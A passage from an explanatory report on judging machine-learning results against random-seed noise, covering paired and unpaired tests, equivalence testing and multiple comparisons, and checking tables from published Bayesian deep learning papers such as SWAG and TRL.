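| 5 | 0.603 | 0.600 | 0.003 |
| Mean | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.004 |

A paper could print any of four error bars for these scores:

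| Bar | A | B | Do the bars overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± standard deviation | 0.0047 | 0.0042 | yes |
| ± standard error | 0.0021 | 0.0019 | they just touch |
| ± two standard errors | 0.0042 | 0.0037 | yes |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.0059 | 0.0052 | yes |

The standard deviation is useful to a reader who will train the method once, because it measures how far a single run tends to land from the average. The standard error measures how precisely five runs determine that average. Two standard errors either side of the mean are often read as a 95% interval, which is about right for 30 runs. With five runs, that interval covers the true mean only 88% of the time, and a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.78.

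Overlap between error bars is a poor test of whether two methods differ. If two methods have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the gap between their means is only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, which chance easily produces. Conversely, 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. With five replicates per method, an unpaired t-test finds a significant difference once the gap exceeds 3.3 times each method's standard error, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 5.6 times. Each bar is also computed from one method's scores, so the bars can't show whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together.

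*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two reinforcement learning algorithms on a simulated running task, using five seeds for each. The 95% intervals barely overlapped, a t-test gave p = 0.031, and a resampling test also found a difference, but the two algorithms perform the same. One in 20 such comparisons gives a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

### Paired and unpaired tests

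If the ten training runs in the invented example are all independent, the comparison is unpaired. The standard error of the gap combines the variances of both methods:

√(0.0047²/5 + 0.0042²/5) = 0.0028

Dividing the gap by this gives t = 0.004 / 0.0028 = 1.4. This is Welch's t-test, which Colas and colleagues recommend because it allows the two methods to have different spreads. The p-value is about 0.20 and the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.0025 to 0.0105, so the data do not show which method is better.

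Now suppose A and B started from the same trained network in each replicate. The data are then the five differences in the last column, which have a standard deviation of 0.0016 and a standard error of 0.0016 / √5 = 0.0007. This gives t = 5.7, a p-value of 0.005, and a 95% interval from 0.0020 to 0.0060. Method B is clearly better, although the scores and their averages are the same as before.

The paired standard error is smaller because a good starting network helps both methods, and subtracting the scores cancels its effect. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, writes the saving as a formula for n pairs:

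variance of the paired gap = variance of the unpaired gap − (2/n) × covariance of A and B

In the example, the covariance is 18.75 × 10⁻⁶, which lowers the variance of the gap from 8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. Matching that precision without pairing would take about 80 independent replicates per method.

#### When pairing is legitimate

Pairing helps only if the two runs' scores are positively correlated. According to the formula, the paired gap varies as much as the unpaired one when the correlation is zero, and more when it is negative. Pairing also makes the estimate of the spread slightly less reliable, because it uses five differences instead of ten scores. With five pairs, the correlation has to be above roughly 0.3 before a paired interval is usually shorter than an unpaired one.

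Sharma ran a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income on the same 22 seeds, and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between the results of runs that shared a seed. The seed set the starting conditions and apparently steered learning towards one of a few tax regimes, with or without the income policy. The 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 when paired by seed and −0.097 to 0.018 when unpaired.

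When image classifiers are trained from scratch, giving two methods the same seed doesn't make their runs similar, because slightly changing one weight at the start of training can produce a network as different as a new seed would. Knopov and Shvai tested this on small CIFAR-10 networks trained with ten shared seeds. The same-seed correlation was −0.23 between two optimisers and −0.44 between two activation functions. With ten pairs, neither is distinguishable from zero, but there is no sign of the positive correlation that pairing needs. In another of their comparisons, the per-image scores of two training methods had a correlation of 0.878 when the seeds matched and 0.876 when they differed.

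Starting from the same network links two runs' results more strongly. The same researchers fine-tuned each of 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT at two learning rates. On the sentiment task, the accuracies at the two rates had a correlation of 0.48.

For the methods in this report, pairing is justified in these cases:

- SWAG and a Laplace approximation start from the same trained network, as they did in the experiments of Jordahn and colleagues.
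- A method is scored with and without temperature scaling, or with and without one of its components, on the same networks.
- Both methods train and test on the same random data split, with a new split for each pair.

In a paired test, each pair needs its own starting network. Five SWAG fits to the same network share its good or bad luck, so testing the five differences would count that luck as an effect of the method. If the deep ensemble was trained separately from the SWAG models, the unpaired test is the right one, even if the seed numbers match.

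Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing whenever there is doubt, because it can't hurt. That is nearly true with 29 or more runs, but not with five. Their appendix also gives the unpaired standard deviation of a difference as the sum of the two standard deviations, which exaggerates the benefit of pairing. Colas and colleagues give the correct value, the square root of the sum of the squares. The design of the experiment should determine whether to use a paired or unpaired test, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false positive rate.

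#### Tests without the normal distribution

The t-tests assume that scores are roughly normal, and five values are too few to confirm this. Tests without that assumption exist, but most need more data. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, ranks the paired differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. With five pairs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, which occurs when all five differences have the same sign, so it can never reach 0.05.

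*AgroVisNet* (2026) ran into this limit. Its new classifier for crop diseases beat six pretrained networks on every one of five seeds, by 0.33 to 0.61 percentage points on average, but the Wilcoxon test found no significant difference from any of them. A significant result would have needed at least six seeds for a single comparison, or eight after correcting for six comparisons.

Another option is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the measured differences, with replacement, and uses the spread of their means as the confidence interval. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a paired bootstrap protocol for experiments with about three seeds. The simplest bootstrap interval is unreliable with so few seeds. With three differences, its 95% interval runs from the smallest to the largest, so it excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the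 time when the two methods are equally good.

### How often one method beats the other

Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to compare two methods by how often a run of one beats a run of the other. They estimate this probability, P(A > B), as the share of pairs in which A scores better, pairing the runs at random if the design has no natural pairs. The probability is 0.5 when the methods perform the same. A should count as an improvement if the probability reaches 0.75, a threshold they chose to match the size of published gains. For independent, normally distributed scores, 0.75 corresponds to a gap between the means of about 0.95 standard deviations.

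They build a 95% confidence interval for the probability by resampling the pairs, then apply three rules:

- If the lower end is 0.5 or less, noise could explain the result.
- If the upper end is 0.75 or less, the gain is too small to matter.
- If the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75, method A is better.

The number of runs comes from a standard formula. With 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, it is

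n ≥ ((1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (0.75 − 0.5)))² = 28.9

or 29 runs per method. For a five-member deep ensemble that means 145 networks.

To check their test, Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparisons using the variances they had measured on five tasks. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of the real improvements. Comparing averages of 50 runs and requiring a gap as large as a typical published one, about two standard deviations, gave under 5% false positives but missed about 90%. Their test, also with 50 runs, gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30%. Comparing averages did badly because the threshold was fixed. A t-test's threshold shrinks as runs are added, so the simulation counts more against fixed thresholds than against averages.

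The test does not work with five replicates. In the invented example, B beats A in all five pairs, so every resample also has five wins and the interval is a single point at 1. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend the test only for probabilities below 0.95. An exact binomial interval for five wins out of five starts at 0.48, just below the 0.5 that would mean A and B are equally likely to win.

Even with 29 runs, a method can pass the rule with an estimated probability below 0.75. A method that wins 20 of the 29 pairs has an estimate of 0.69 and an interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.86, and it passes because the rule compares 0.75 with the upper end of the interval. The probability also depends on the pairing. For normally distributed scores with the means and spreads of the invented example, it is about 0.74 if the runs are independent and 0.99 if each pair shares a starting network. A tiny but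 consistent gain can therefore have a probability near 1, so a paper that reports the probability should also give the size of the gap.

### Many methods, datasets and scores

A paper that compares a new method with three baselines on two datasets using two scores makes 12 comparisons. If the new method is no better than any baseline and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

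The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 12 comparisons each p-value must be below 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042. Even the paired result in the invented example, with p = 0.0048, would narrowly fail. The Holm procedure, which *AgroVisNet* used, is less strict but protects equally well against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 12, the next smallest with 0.05 / 11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

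Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids most of this. If the main claim is that a method has a lower NLL than a five-member deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, the test of that claim needs no correction, and the other eleven comparisons can appear as supporting detail. Knopov and Shvai point out that a single claim covering all the comparisons, such as "equivalent to the baseline on all three datasets", needs no correction either, because every test must succeed for the claim to stand.

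Some researchers pool several datasets into one test, such as the Wilcoxon test with one difference per dataset. The number of datasets is then the sample size, and Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine learning papers typically use only three to five. With so few, they favour Dror and colleagues' approach of accepting a method only if it improves results on every dataset.

Bold type causes a similar problem in large tables because it usually marks only the best average. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend highlighting every method whose result is statistically indistinguishable from the best. They concede that in competitions with hundreds of entries, a different test set might have produced a different winner.

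### Reporting the best seed

The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. In the invented example, A's best run has an NLL of 0.603, which beats B's average of 0.605 even though A is the worse method. Colas and colleagues note that some papers in reinforcement learning averaged only their best runs.

Choosing a seed by its score on validation images is legitimate, but it should gain almost nothing for fully trained classifiers, because a seed that scores well by chance does not keep that advantage on new images. A researcher who does this should treat the choice as part of the method, so that each replicate trains several networks and picks one, and should apply the same procedure to the baseline.

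Peer review also favors lucky runs. Picard points out that major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and reviewers are more likely to accept those with the best scores. Competing teams therefore search for lucky seeds collectively, even if each team runs only one. He recommends reporting the minimum and maximum along with the mean and standard deviation. The extremes make a lucky run visible, but they can be compared only between methods with the same number of runs.

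### Differences too small to matter

With enough replicates, even a real difference too small to matter becomes statistically significant. Conversely, a test that finds no difference does not show that two methods are equally good. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, two versions of the system differed by only 0.03 percentage points over three seeds, but the 95% interval ran from −1.79 to 1.72 points, and the paper states that this does not establish equal performance.

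Equivalence testing handles both mistakes. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the largest gap between two methods that would not matter in practice. The methods count as equivalent if the data rule out a gap of δ or more in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and Knopov and Shvai show that both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −δ and δ.

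The paired example has a 90% interval of 0.0025 to 0.0055. With a margin of 0.01, methods A and B count as equivalent, even though B is almost certainly better. With a margin of 0.002, B is better by enough to matter, and with a margin of 0.004, the result is inconclusive. An NLL gap of 0.004 means the typical probability of the true class is 0.4% higher, and whether that is worth an extra day of training depends on the use.

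Proving equivalence often takes more runs than a paper can afford. For two methods that are truly equal, with standard deviation s, 80% power requires about

n ≥ 2s² (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ² ≈ 17 (s/δ)²

replicates per method. With s = 0.0045 and a margin of 0.004, that is 22. Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five even when the formula gives fewer. If the methods differ slightly, the number climbs quickly. In one of their examples it rose from 12 runs per method to 42 when the true gap was a little over half the margin.

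One study tested whether five runs are enough to compare training choices, using a public collection of small CIFAR-10 networks. With ten pairs of runs, two optimisers were equivalent to within one percentage point of accuracy, and so were two activation functions. When it repeated the test on every possible set of five of the ten pairs, only 7% of the sets showed equivalence for the optimisers and 9% for the activation functions.

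#### Choosing the number from a pilot

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers (2026)*, a practical guide for engineers, describes "how many seeds, and why that many?" as one of the most common questions from reviewers. It recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds to measure the spread of the paired differences, then computing the number of seeds needed from that spread and the smallest improvement worth having.

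A pilot of five runs is less reliable because its standard deviation may be far off. Knopov and Shvai tested this procedure on 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seeds. They used five pilot runs per method to compute the number of runs needed for 80% power, then tested equivalence on fresh runs. The tests succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time. Two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs, partly because 60% of the pilots contained none of the worst 5% of seeds. Replacing the measured variance with a cautious upper estimate raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs. For two groups of five, which give eight degrees of freedom, using the upper estimate means multiplying the pilot's standard deviation by 1.3.

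Pilot runs used to choose the number of runs should not enter the final test. If they do, the test reuses the data that determined its sample size, and its error rate is no longer guaranteed.

### Where five comes from, and what conferences ask

Custom and limited compute explain the habit of running five seeds better than statistics does. Colas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Henderson and colleagues in which every deep reinforcement learning paper reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did the survey's own experiments. Bouthillier and colleagues observe that most researchers have enough compute for only a few training runs. None of these papers uses a power calculation to justify five seeds, and the calculations above show why that would be hard for gaps smaller than two standard deviations.

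Conferences ask authors to explain their error bars but let them choose the number of runs. On the 2025 checklist for AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, authors mark yes, no or not applicable to indicate whether their paper clearly defines its statistics and error bars, for example with respect to the random seed over repeated runs. *When +1% Is Not Enough* complains that major conferences' checklists encourage authors to report seeds and settings but don't settle how many runs are enough.

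A reader needs more than the checklist requires. For each comparison, a paper should print:

- the number of replicates, and what one replicate includes, such as "five ensembles of five networks, with no network in two ensembles"
- which random choices varied between replicates and which stayed fixed, including the hyperparameter search and the data split
- the mean and standard deviation for each method, with the meaning of the ± sign in the caption
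- the gap between the methods with its 95% confidence interval, and whether the test was paired and why
- the number of comparisons made, and any correction for them
- every individual score, in an appendix or a file

The individual scores are the most useful item on the list because a reader can compute all the others from them. Five replicates of two methods give ten scores. If each pair shares a starting network, the summary of the invented example would be "A 0.609 ± 0.005, B 0.605 ± 0.004 (mean ± standard deviation, five replicates); paired gap 0.0040, 95% interval 0.0020 to 0.0060."

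## Checking published gains against seed noise

Most papers report a mean, a ± value and the number of runs, but not the individual scores. Those three numbers are enough for an unpaired t-test, and they also let a reader calculate the best and worst possible results of a paired test. If two methods have standard deviations s_A and s_B, the standard deviation of their paired differences lies between |s_A − s_B|, when the scores are perfectly positively correlated, and s_A + s_B, when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

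The gains below fall into three groups. A gain is clear if it passes the 5% threshold under every pairing and rounding that the printed numbers allow. It is within noise if it is no larger than its standard error. Any gain in between is undecided. It may well be real, but the runs don't provide enough evidence to tell.

### SWAG against its rivals, with the spread

Maddox and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks three times and reported the standard deviation of each score. These are four of their NLL comparisons. SWAG-Diagonal is SWAG without the low-rank term, and a negative gap means SWAG did worse.

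| Network and dataset | SWAG | Rival | Rival's NLL | Gap | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 0.1232 ± 0.0022 | SWAG-Diagonal | 0.1251 ± 0.0029 | 0.0019 | 0.9 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.6595 ± 0.0019 | SWA with temperature scaling | 0.6770 ± 0.0191 | 0.0175 | 1.6 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.6078 ± 0.0006 | SWA with temperature scaling | 0.6134 ± 0.0023 | 0.0056 | 4.1 |
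| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.1122 ± 0.0009 | SWA | 0.1075 ± 0.0004 | −0.0047 | −8.3 |

The next table adds the unpaired 95% interval for each gap and the range of paired t values that the standard deviations allow. With three pairs, a paired t has to exceed 4.30 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level.

| Network and dataset | 95% interval for the gap | Possible paired t | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
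| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | −0.004 to 0.008 | 0.6 to 4.7 | within noise |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | −0.029 to 0.064 | 1.4 to 1.8 | undecided |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.0003 to 0.011 | 3.3 to 5.7 | undecided |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | −0.007 to −0.003 | −16 to −6 | clearly worse |

On CIFAR-10 with PreResNet-164, full SWAG beats the diagonal version by less than the standard error of the gap. A paired test could find the gap significant only if the two versions' scores had a correlation above 0.99. The scores may well be strongly correlated, since both versions probably came from the same training runs, but a correlation that high is a lot to assume.

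The CIFAR-100 gap for the same network is nine times as large but still inconclusive, because the NLL of temperature-scaled SWA varied so much between runs. Zhan and colleagues measure this variation by the typical distance of a run from the average, expressed as a percentage of the average. It is about 2.8% for temperature-scaled SWA, slightly more than the 2.6% gap, and 0.3% for SWAG. SWAG's smaller spread may itself be an advantage (an F-test on the two variances gives p = 0.02), but the evidence is weak because this pair is among the most extreme in a large table and three runs give a poor estimate of spread. About a dozen runs of each method would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 2.6% gap.

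For WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, t is 4.1 and the p-value is about 0.04. The same t would be decisive with many runs, but this test has only about 2.3 degrees of freedom because nearly all the variation comes from one method's three runs.

SWAG has the worse NLL for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and pairing the runs would not change that. The gap of 0.0047 is small, equivalent to lowering the typical probability of the true class by about 0.5%. Maddox and colleagues claim that SWAG performs "comparably or better than all the considered alternatives", which holds here only if a 0.5% difference counts as comparable.

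#### Small gains that recur

Judging each row separately can also dismiss real gains. Full SWAG has a lower mean NLL than SWAG-Diagonal in seven of eight comparisons, winning five of six on the CIFAR datasets and both on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, the gap is 0.068 (t = 24). So although the 0.0019 gap is within noise by itself, it belongs to a pattern that is probably real. SWAG also beats temperature-scaled SWA in seven of eight comparisons.

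If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least seven of eight independent comparisons 7% of the time. These eight comparisons share three datasets, so they are not independent, and a formal test that accounted for this would give weaker evidence. The sizes of the gaps add some evidence that the count ignores. Overall, SWAG usually beats temperature-scaled SWA on NLL, by an amount that depends on the network, but it loses on WRN-28-10 with CIFAR-10.

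#### When ECE disagrees

More seeds would not settle every disagreement in these tables. For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, NLL and ECE rank the methods very differently:

| Method | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.6595 ± 0.0019 | 0.0587 ± 0.0048 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.6770 ± 0.0191 | 0.0175 ± 0.0037 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 0.6837 ± 0.0186 | 0.0239 ± 0.0047 |
| SGLD | 0.6981 ± 0.0052 | 0.0363 ± 0.0008 |
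| SWA | 0.7370 ± 0.0265 | 0.0700 ± 0.0056 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.7881 ± 0.0025 | 0.0158 ± 0.0014 |
| Ordinary network | 0.9465 ± 0.0191 | 0.1012 ± 0.0009 |

SWAG ranks first on NLL and fifth on ECE, while the Laplace approximation ranks sixth on NLL and first on ECE. Both differences are far larger than seed noise (t = 71 on NLL and 15 on ECE). A paper that reported only ECE would make SWAG look like one of the weaker methods.

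Part of the reason is that higher accuracy does not by itself lower ECE, and SWAG classified 79.9% of the images correctly against 78.5% for Laplace. SWAG may also have been underconfident. Its Gaussian is wider than SWAG-Diagonal's and lowers confidence more. ECE fell from 0.070 for SWA to 0.024 for SWAG-Diagonal, then rose to 0.059 for SWAG, which would be consistent with SWAG lowering confidence too far. The signed ECE would show whether SWAG was underconfident.

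The same reversal occurs on ImageNet. With a ResNet-152, SWAG has the lower NLL and temperature-scaled SWA the lower ECE, 0.018 against 0.028.

#### A spread of zero

Maddox and colleagues report every ImageNet score with ± 0.0000, or ± 0.00 for accuracy, which repeated training can't produce. Picard's ImageNet runs also started from pretrained networks, but their accuracy still had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, which would be visible at two decimals.

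Each ImageNet score probably comes from one run. Maddox and colleagues report three runs only for CIFAR, and they started each ImageNet experiment from a single downloaded network. Nobody can therefore compute a standard error for SWAG's lead of 0.0021 over temperature-scaled SWA on ResNet-152, so we can't tell whether that lead is larger than seed noise.

The zeros also appear in the STL-10 tests for PreResNet-164 and WRN-28-10, where SWAG had its largest advantage. For VGG-16, which does have a spread, SWAG's NLL was 1.140 ± 0.034, against 1.408 ± 0.051 for temperature-scaled SWA. That gap is clear (t = 7.6), so SWAG's advantage on shifted images does not depend on the rows with zeros.

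The printed zero is also a sign that the researchers may have calculated standard deviations by dividing by n, which gives exactly zero for a single run. The usual formula divides by n − 1 and is undefined for a single run. If they divided by n throughout, every three-run standard deviation in their tables is too small by a factor of √(3/2) = 1.22. For WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, correcting this would lower t from 4.1 to 3.3 and raise the p-value to about 0.07. SWAG would still be clearly worse on CIFAR-10.

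### A recent table with five replicates

*Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) reports nearly everything a reader needs to check a gain against seed noise. Its main table covers five independently trained networks on CIFAR-100, gives sample standard deviations, and includes a deep ensemble and diagonal SWAG. The paper was previously titled *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, and its NLLs of 0.951 and 0.960 were the example of a narrow published gap.

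The method, Tubular Low-Rank Laplace (TRL), starts from one trained network and finds the 30 directions in which the training loss curves most steeply. It takes small steps away from the network, at first in a random direction that avoids those 30, and corrects each step to keep the loss low. This gives a path of 40 stored weight settings. TRL draws a network by picking a random point on the path and adding Gaussian noise along the steep directions, with a width chosen on validation images. It recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics and averages 25 such draws.

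These are the gains of TRL over other methods, with unpaired t values computed from the printed means and deviations:

| Compared with | Score | TRL | Rival | t | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | ECE | 0.013 ± 0.002 | 0.028 ± 0.004 | 7.4 | clear |
| Temperature scaling | NLL | 0.951 ± 0.006 | 0.960 ± 0.006 | 2.4 | undecided |
| Monte Carlo dropout | NLL | 0.951 ± 0.006 | 0.953 ± 0.021 | 0.2 | within noise |
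| Low-rank Laplace | NLL | 0.951 ± 0.006 | 0.985 ± 0.006 | 9.0 | clear |
| SWAG-Diagonal | NLL | 0.951 ± 0.006 | 1.040 ± 0.007 | 22 | clear |
| Deep ensemble | ECE | 0.013 ± 0.002 | 0.017 ± 0.002 | 3.2 | undecided |
| Deep ensemble | NLL | 0.951 ± 0.006 | 0.805 ± 0.007 | −35 | clearly worse |

Rounding could determine whether the NLL gap to temperature scaling passes the significance threshold. Because the values are rounded to three decimals, the true gap could be anything from 0.008 to 0.010 and the standard deviations from 0.0055 to 0.0065. The unpaired t could therefore be between 1.9 and 2.9, and the threshold is 2.31.

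TRL and temperature scaling started from the same five networks, though, so a paired test is appropriate. The gap would be significant under that test if the two sets of scores had a correlation above about 0.3. Scores from methods that share a starting network are often more strongly correlated than that, so this gain is probably real, and anyone with the five pairs of scores could quickly check. For ECE, David reports that TRL did better on all five networks, and the gap is significant whatever the correlation.

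The advantage over the deep ensemble on ECE is less certain than t = 3.2 suggests. It also depends on rounding, and David notes that the ensemble does better under some other estimators of calibration error. Temperature scaling did slightly better on a version of ECE that covers every class.

Apart from the loss to the ensemble, the clearest difference in the table is the 0.089 gain over SWAG-Diagonal, but it is also the least informative. SWAG-Diagonal has the same NLL (1.040) and ECE (0.096) as the ordinary network, whereas Maddox and colleagues found that it lowered the NLL of three CIFAR-100 networks by between 0.18 and 0.71. The SWAG baseline here most likely took steps too small to move the weights, so the gain is weak evidence of an improvement over SWAG. Running more seeds would not reveal this problem, because all five runs share it.

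#### What the paper claims

David's claims mostly match these results. The abstract limits the comparison to the "evaluated" baselines, and the text says that deep ensembles have the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score but need five training runs. It also says that temperature scaling explains most of the improvement in NLL and beats TRL on ImageNet.

The ablations remove or replace parts of the method. Over three networks, noise around the original network alone gave an NLL of 0.958 ± 0.005, and noise along the whole path gave 0.956 ± 0.004. The path's gain of 0.002 is within the spread of the results, and David attributes most of the benefit on CIFAR-100 to the added noise. Replacing the 30 steep directions with random ones worsened ECE but improved NLL on all five networks.

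On corrupted images, temperature scaling had a mean NLL of 2.390 ± 0.041 over three networks, against 2.464 ± 0.047 for TRL. Temperature scaling did better on all three, but if the methods were equally good, one of them would still win all three a quarter of the time, and t is only 2.1. So this result, which goes against the new method, is also inconclusive.

On ImageNet, TRL lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 in all ten evaluation splits. This shows that the result does not depend on a lucky set of test images, but only retraining the network would show how much it varies with the seed.

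### Tables that lack a baseline or enough seeds

#### Five seeds, no SWAG

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* compares BatchEnsemble, an existing method, with a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its ± values give 95% intervals over five seeds, so each ± value equals 2.78 standard errors.

| Method | NLL, with 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.237 ± 0.003 | 94.1% |
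| BatchEnsemble | 0.230 ± 0.006 | 93.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.210 ± 0.007 | 93.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.152 ± 0.003 | 95.2% |

The deep ensemble beat BatchEnsemble by 0.078 (t = 32), but the paper's main claim is that BatchEnsemble performs much like a single network. A large p-value would not prove this claim of near-equality. BatchEnsemble did slightly better than the single network, by 0.007 (t = 2.9, 90% interval 0.002 to 0.012), while the deep ensemble improved on the single network by 0.085. BatchEnsemble thus captured about 8% of the deep ensemble's gain, and very likely less than 15%, which supports the claim better than a non-significant difference would.

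The paper slightly overstates its results when it says deep ensembles had the best accuracy on every benchmark. On heavily corrupted images, dropout reached 57.8% and the ensemble 57.5%, a difference that is not statistically significant (t = 1.3). The researchers also note that earlier work, which reported better results for BatchEnsemble, used larger networks and trained them for at least 250 epochs instead of 75. Their conclusion may not apply at that scale, and running more seeds at 75 epochs would not show whether it does.

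#### Three seeds, no deep ensemble

Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, derive CBOpt, a family of optimisers based on possibility theory, which describes uncertainty by degrees of possibility that need not add up to one. A CBOpt network needs only one forward pass per test image. They ran each method with three seeds and compared CBOpt with SWAG on two datasets, but not on CIFAR-100, and they did not test a deep ensemble.

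| Dataset | CBOpt | Rival | t | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.252 ± 0.004 | IVON, 0.258 ± 0.001 | 2.5 | undecided |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.296 ± 0.009 | SGD, 0.308 ± 0.011 | 1.5 | undecided |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.296 ± 0.009 | SWAG, 0.251 ± 0.004 | −7.9 | clearly worse |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.231 ± 0.005 | Monte Carlo dropout, 1.298 ± 0.016 | 6.9 | clear |

These NLLs are for the CBOpt version with the lowest NLL on each dataset. That version's gain on CIFAR-100 is clear. Singh and colleagues say all three versions beat the baselines on CIFAR-100 on every score except ECE, but another version had the same mean NLL as dropout, 1.298. They call CBOpt competitive on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy of 91.0% supports that description better than its NLL does. They also point out that the CIFAR-10 comparison favours SWAG, which averaged 64 sampled networks for each prediction.

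The networks are also weak by current standards. The best CIFAR-100 accuracy was 67.4%, while an ordinary WRN-28-10 trained by Maddox and colleagues reached 80.8%. A new optimiser may help a poorly fitted network more than a well-fitted one.

Singh and colleagues bold the best result and every result within one standard deviation of it. This is better than bolding only the best result, but it is too strict with three seeds, because two methods with equal standard deviations then differ significantly only if their means are about 2.3 standard deviations apart. A method 1.5 standard deviations behind the best is not bolded, even though the difference between them isn't significant.

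#### Methods that look for flat solutions

In *Flat Posterior Does Matter For Bayesian Model Averaging*, Lim, Yeom and colleagues (2024) train Bayesian neural networks to reach flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on it. They add their method, FP-BMA, to variational inference, MCMC and SWAG, and state that it is superior with all three on both CIFAR datasets.

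For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, FP-BMA lowered the NLL of variational inference from 0.632 ± 0.008 to 0.431 ± 0.001, a gap well beyond seed noise whether the ± is a standard deviation or a standard error. For a vision transformer, FP-BMA raised the accuracy of variational inference from 75.81 ± 0.88% to 76.23 ± 0.44%. If the ± is a standard deviation, t would reach 2 only with about 22 runs per method, so with three or five runs this gain is within noise. On CIFAR-100 with the same transformer, the ECE was 0.038 with FP-BMA and 0.037 without it.

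The table also includes a strong non-Bayesian baseline, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a single network to keep its loss low when its weights move in the worst nearby direction. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with SAM had an NLL of 0.389 ± 0.065, and FP-BMA with MCMC had 0.393 ± 0.001. FP-BMA's average was no better, but its spread was much smaller. Lim and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the ResNet-18, and ordinary training reached only 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the large gains may not carry over to networks that reach 95%.

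#### Seeds that change only part of the network

Ray and Srivastava tested their classifier VOLTA with three seeds and t-tests, and concluded that it "matches or outperforms most baselines". A t-test with three seeds per method reliably detects only gaps of about three standard deviations or larger, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that VOLTA matches a baseline.

Ray and Srivastava also computed VOLTA's pretrained ResNet-18 features once and reused them for every seed. A new seed therefore changed only VOLTA's small final layers, whereas it changed the whole network for most of the baselines. VOLTA's scores may well vary less for that reason alone, and its error bars do not include the variation that would come from pretraining the ResNet-18 again.

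#### Better calibration, worse likelihood

In *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025), five-member deep ensembles have the best test loss and accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but networks refined by the paper's sampling method have lower ECE. The paper describes the ensembles' calibration as consistently worse. This finding is useful if users will not recalibrate the probabilities, but it is incomplete evidence that the refined networks are better until someone compares them with temperature-scaled ensembles.

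### Questions to put to a table

The order of these questions saves work, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later arithmetic pointless.

1. Which comparison carries the claim? Find the new method's main score and the strongest baseline for it. If the table has no deep ensemble, no temperature-scaled network or no SWAG, the claim covers only the methods that are there.

2. Do the baselines work? Compare their scores with those in other papers for a similar network. A SWAG row that equals the ordinary network's row, or a CIFAR-100 accuracy ten points below the usual level, is reason to stop.

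3. What does the ± measure, and over how many runs? Convert it to a standard deviation. A row of zeros probably means one run.

4. What changed between runs? Look for shared pretrained weights, frozen features, overlapping ensembles, a single hyperparameter search, or splits that regroup only the test images. Each of these makes the error bar too small for a claim about retraining.

5. Is the gap larger than the noise? If both methods have about the same standard deviation, the gap has to exceed 2.3 of them with three runs per method, 1.5 with five and 0.9 with ten. If the methods share starting networks, work out the best and worst paired t as well. If the answer changes when the last printed digit moves by half a unit, the gain is undecided.

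6. Is the gap large enough to matter? Convert an NLL gap into a change in the typical probability of the true class, and ask how many extra ensemble members would buy the same gain.

7. Do the other scores agree? A gain in ECE with a loss in NLL may only mean that the new method suits its own temperature better. Look for both methods' NLL after temperature scaling.

8. Does the gain recur? Count the datasets and networks on which the new method wins, including the rows that the text leaves out. Five small wins on five different datasets can be better evidence than one significant result, provided that the researchers chose the datasets before seeing the scores.

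9. Does the wording fit the answer? "Outperforms" needs a clear gain, and "matches" needs an interval narrow enough to rule out a gap that matters. If a gain is undecided, the individual scores or a few more runs may settle it, and it is worth asking the authors for them before dismissing the method.
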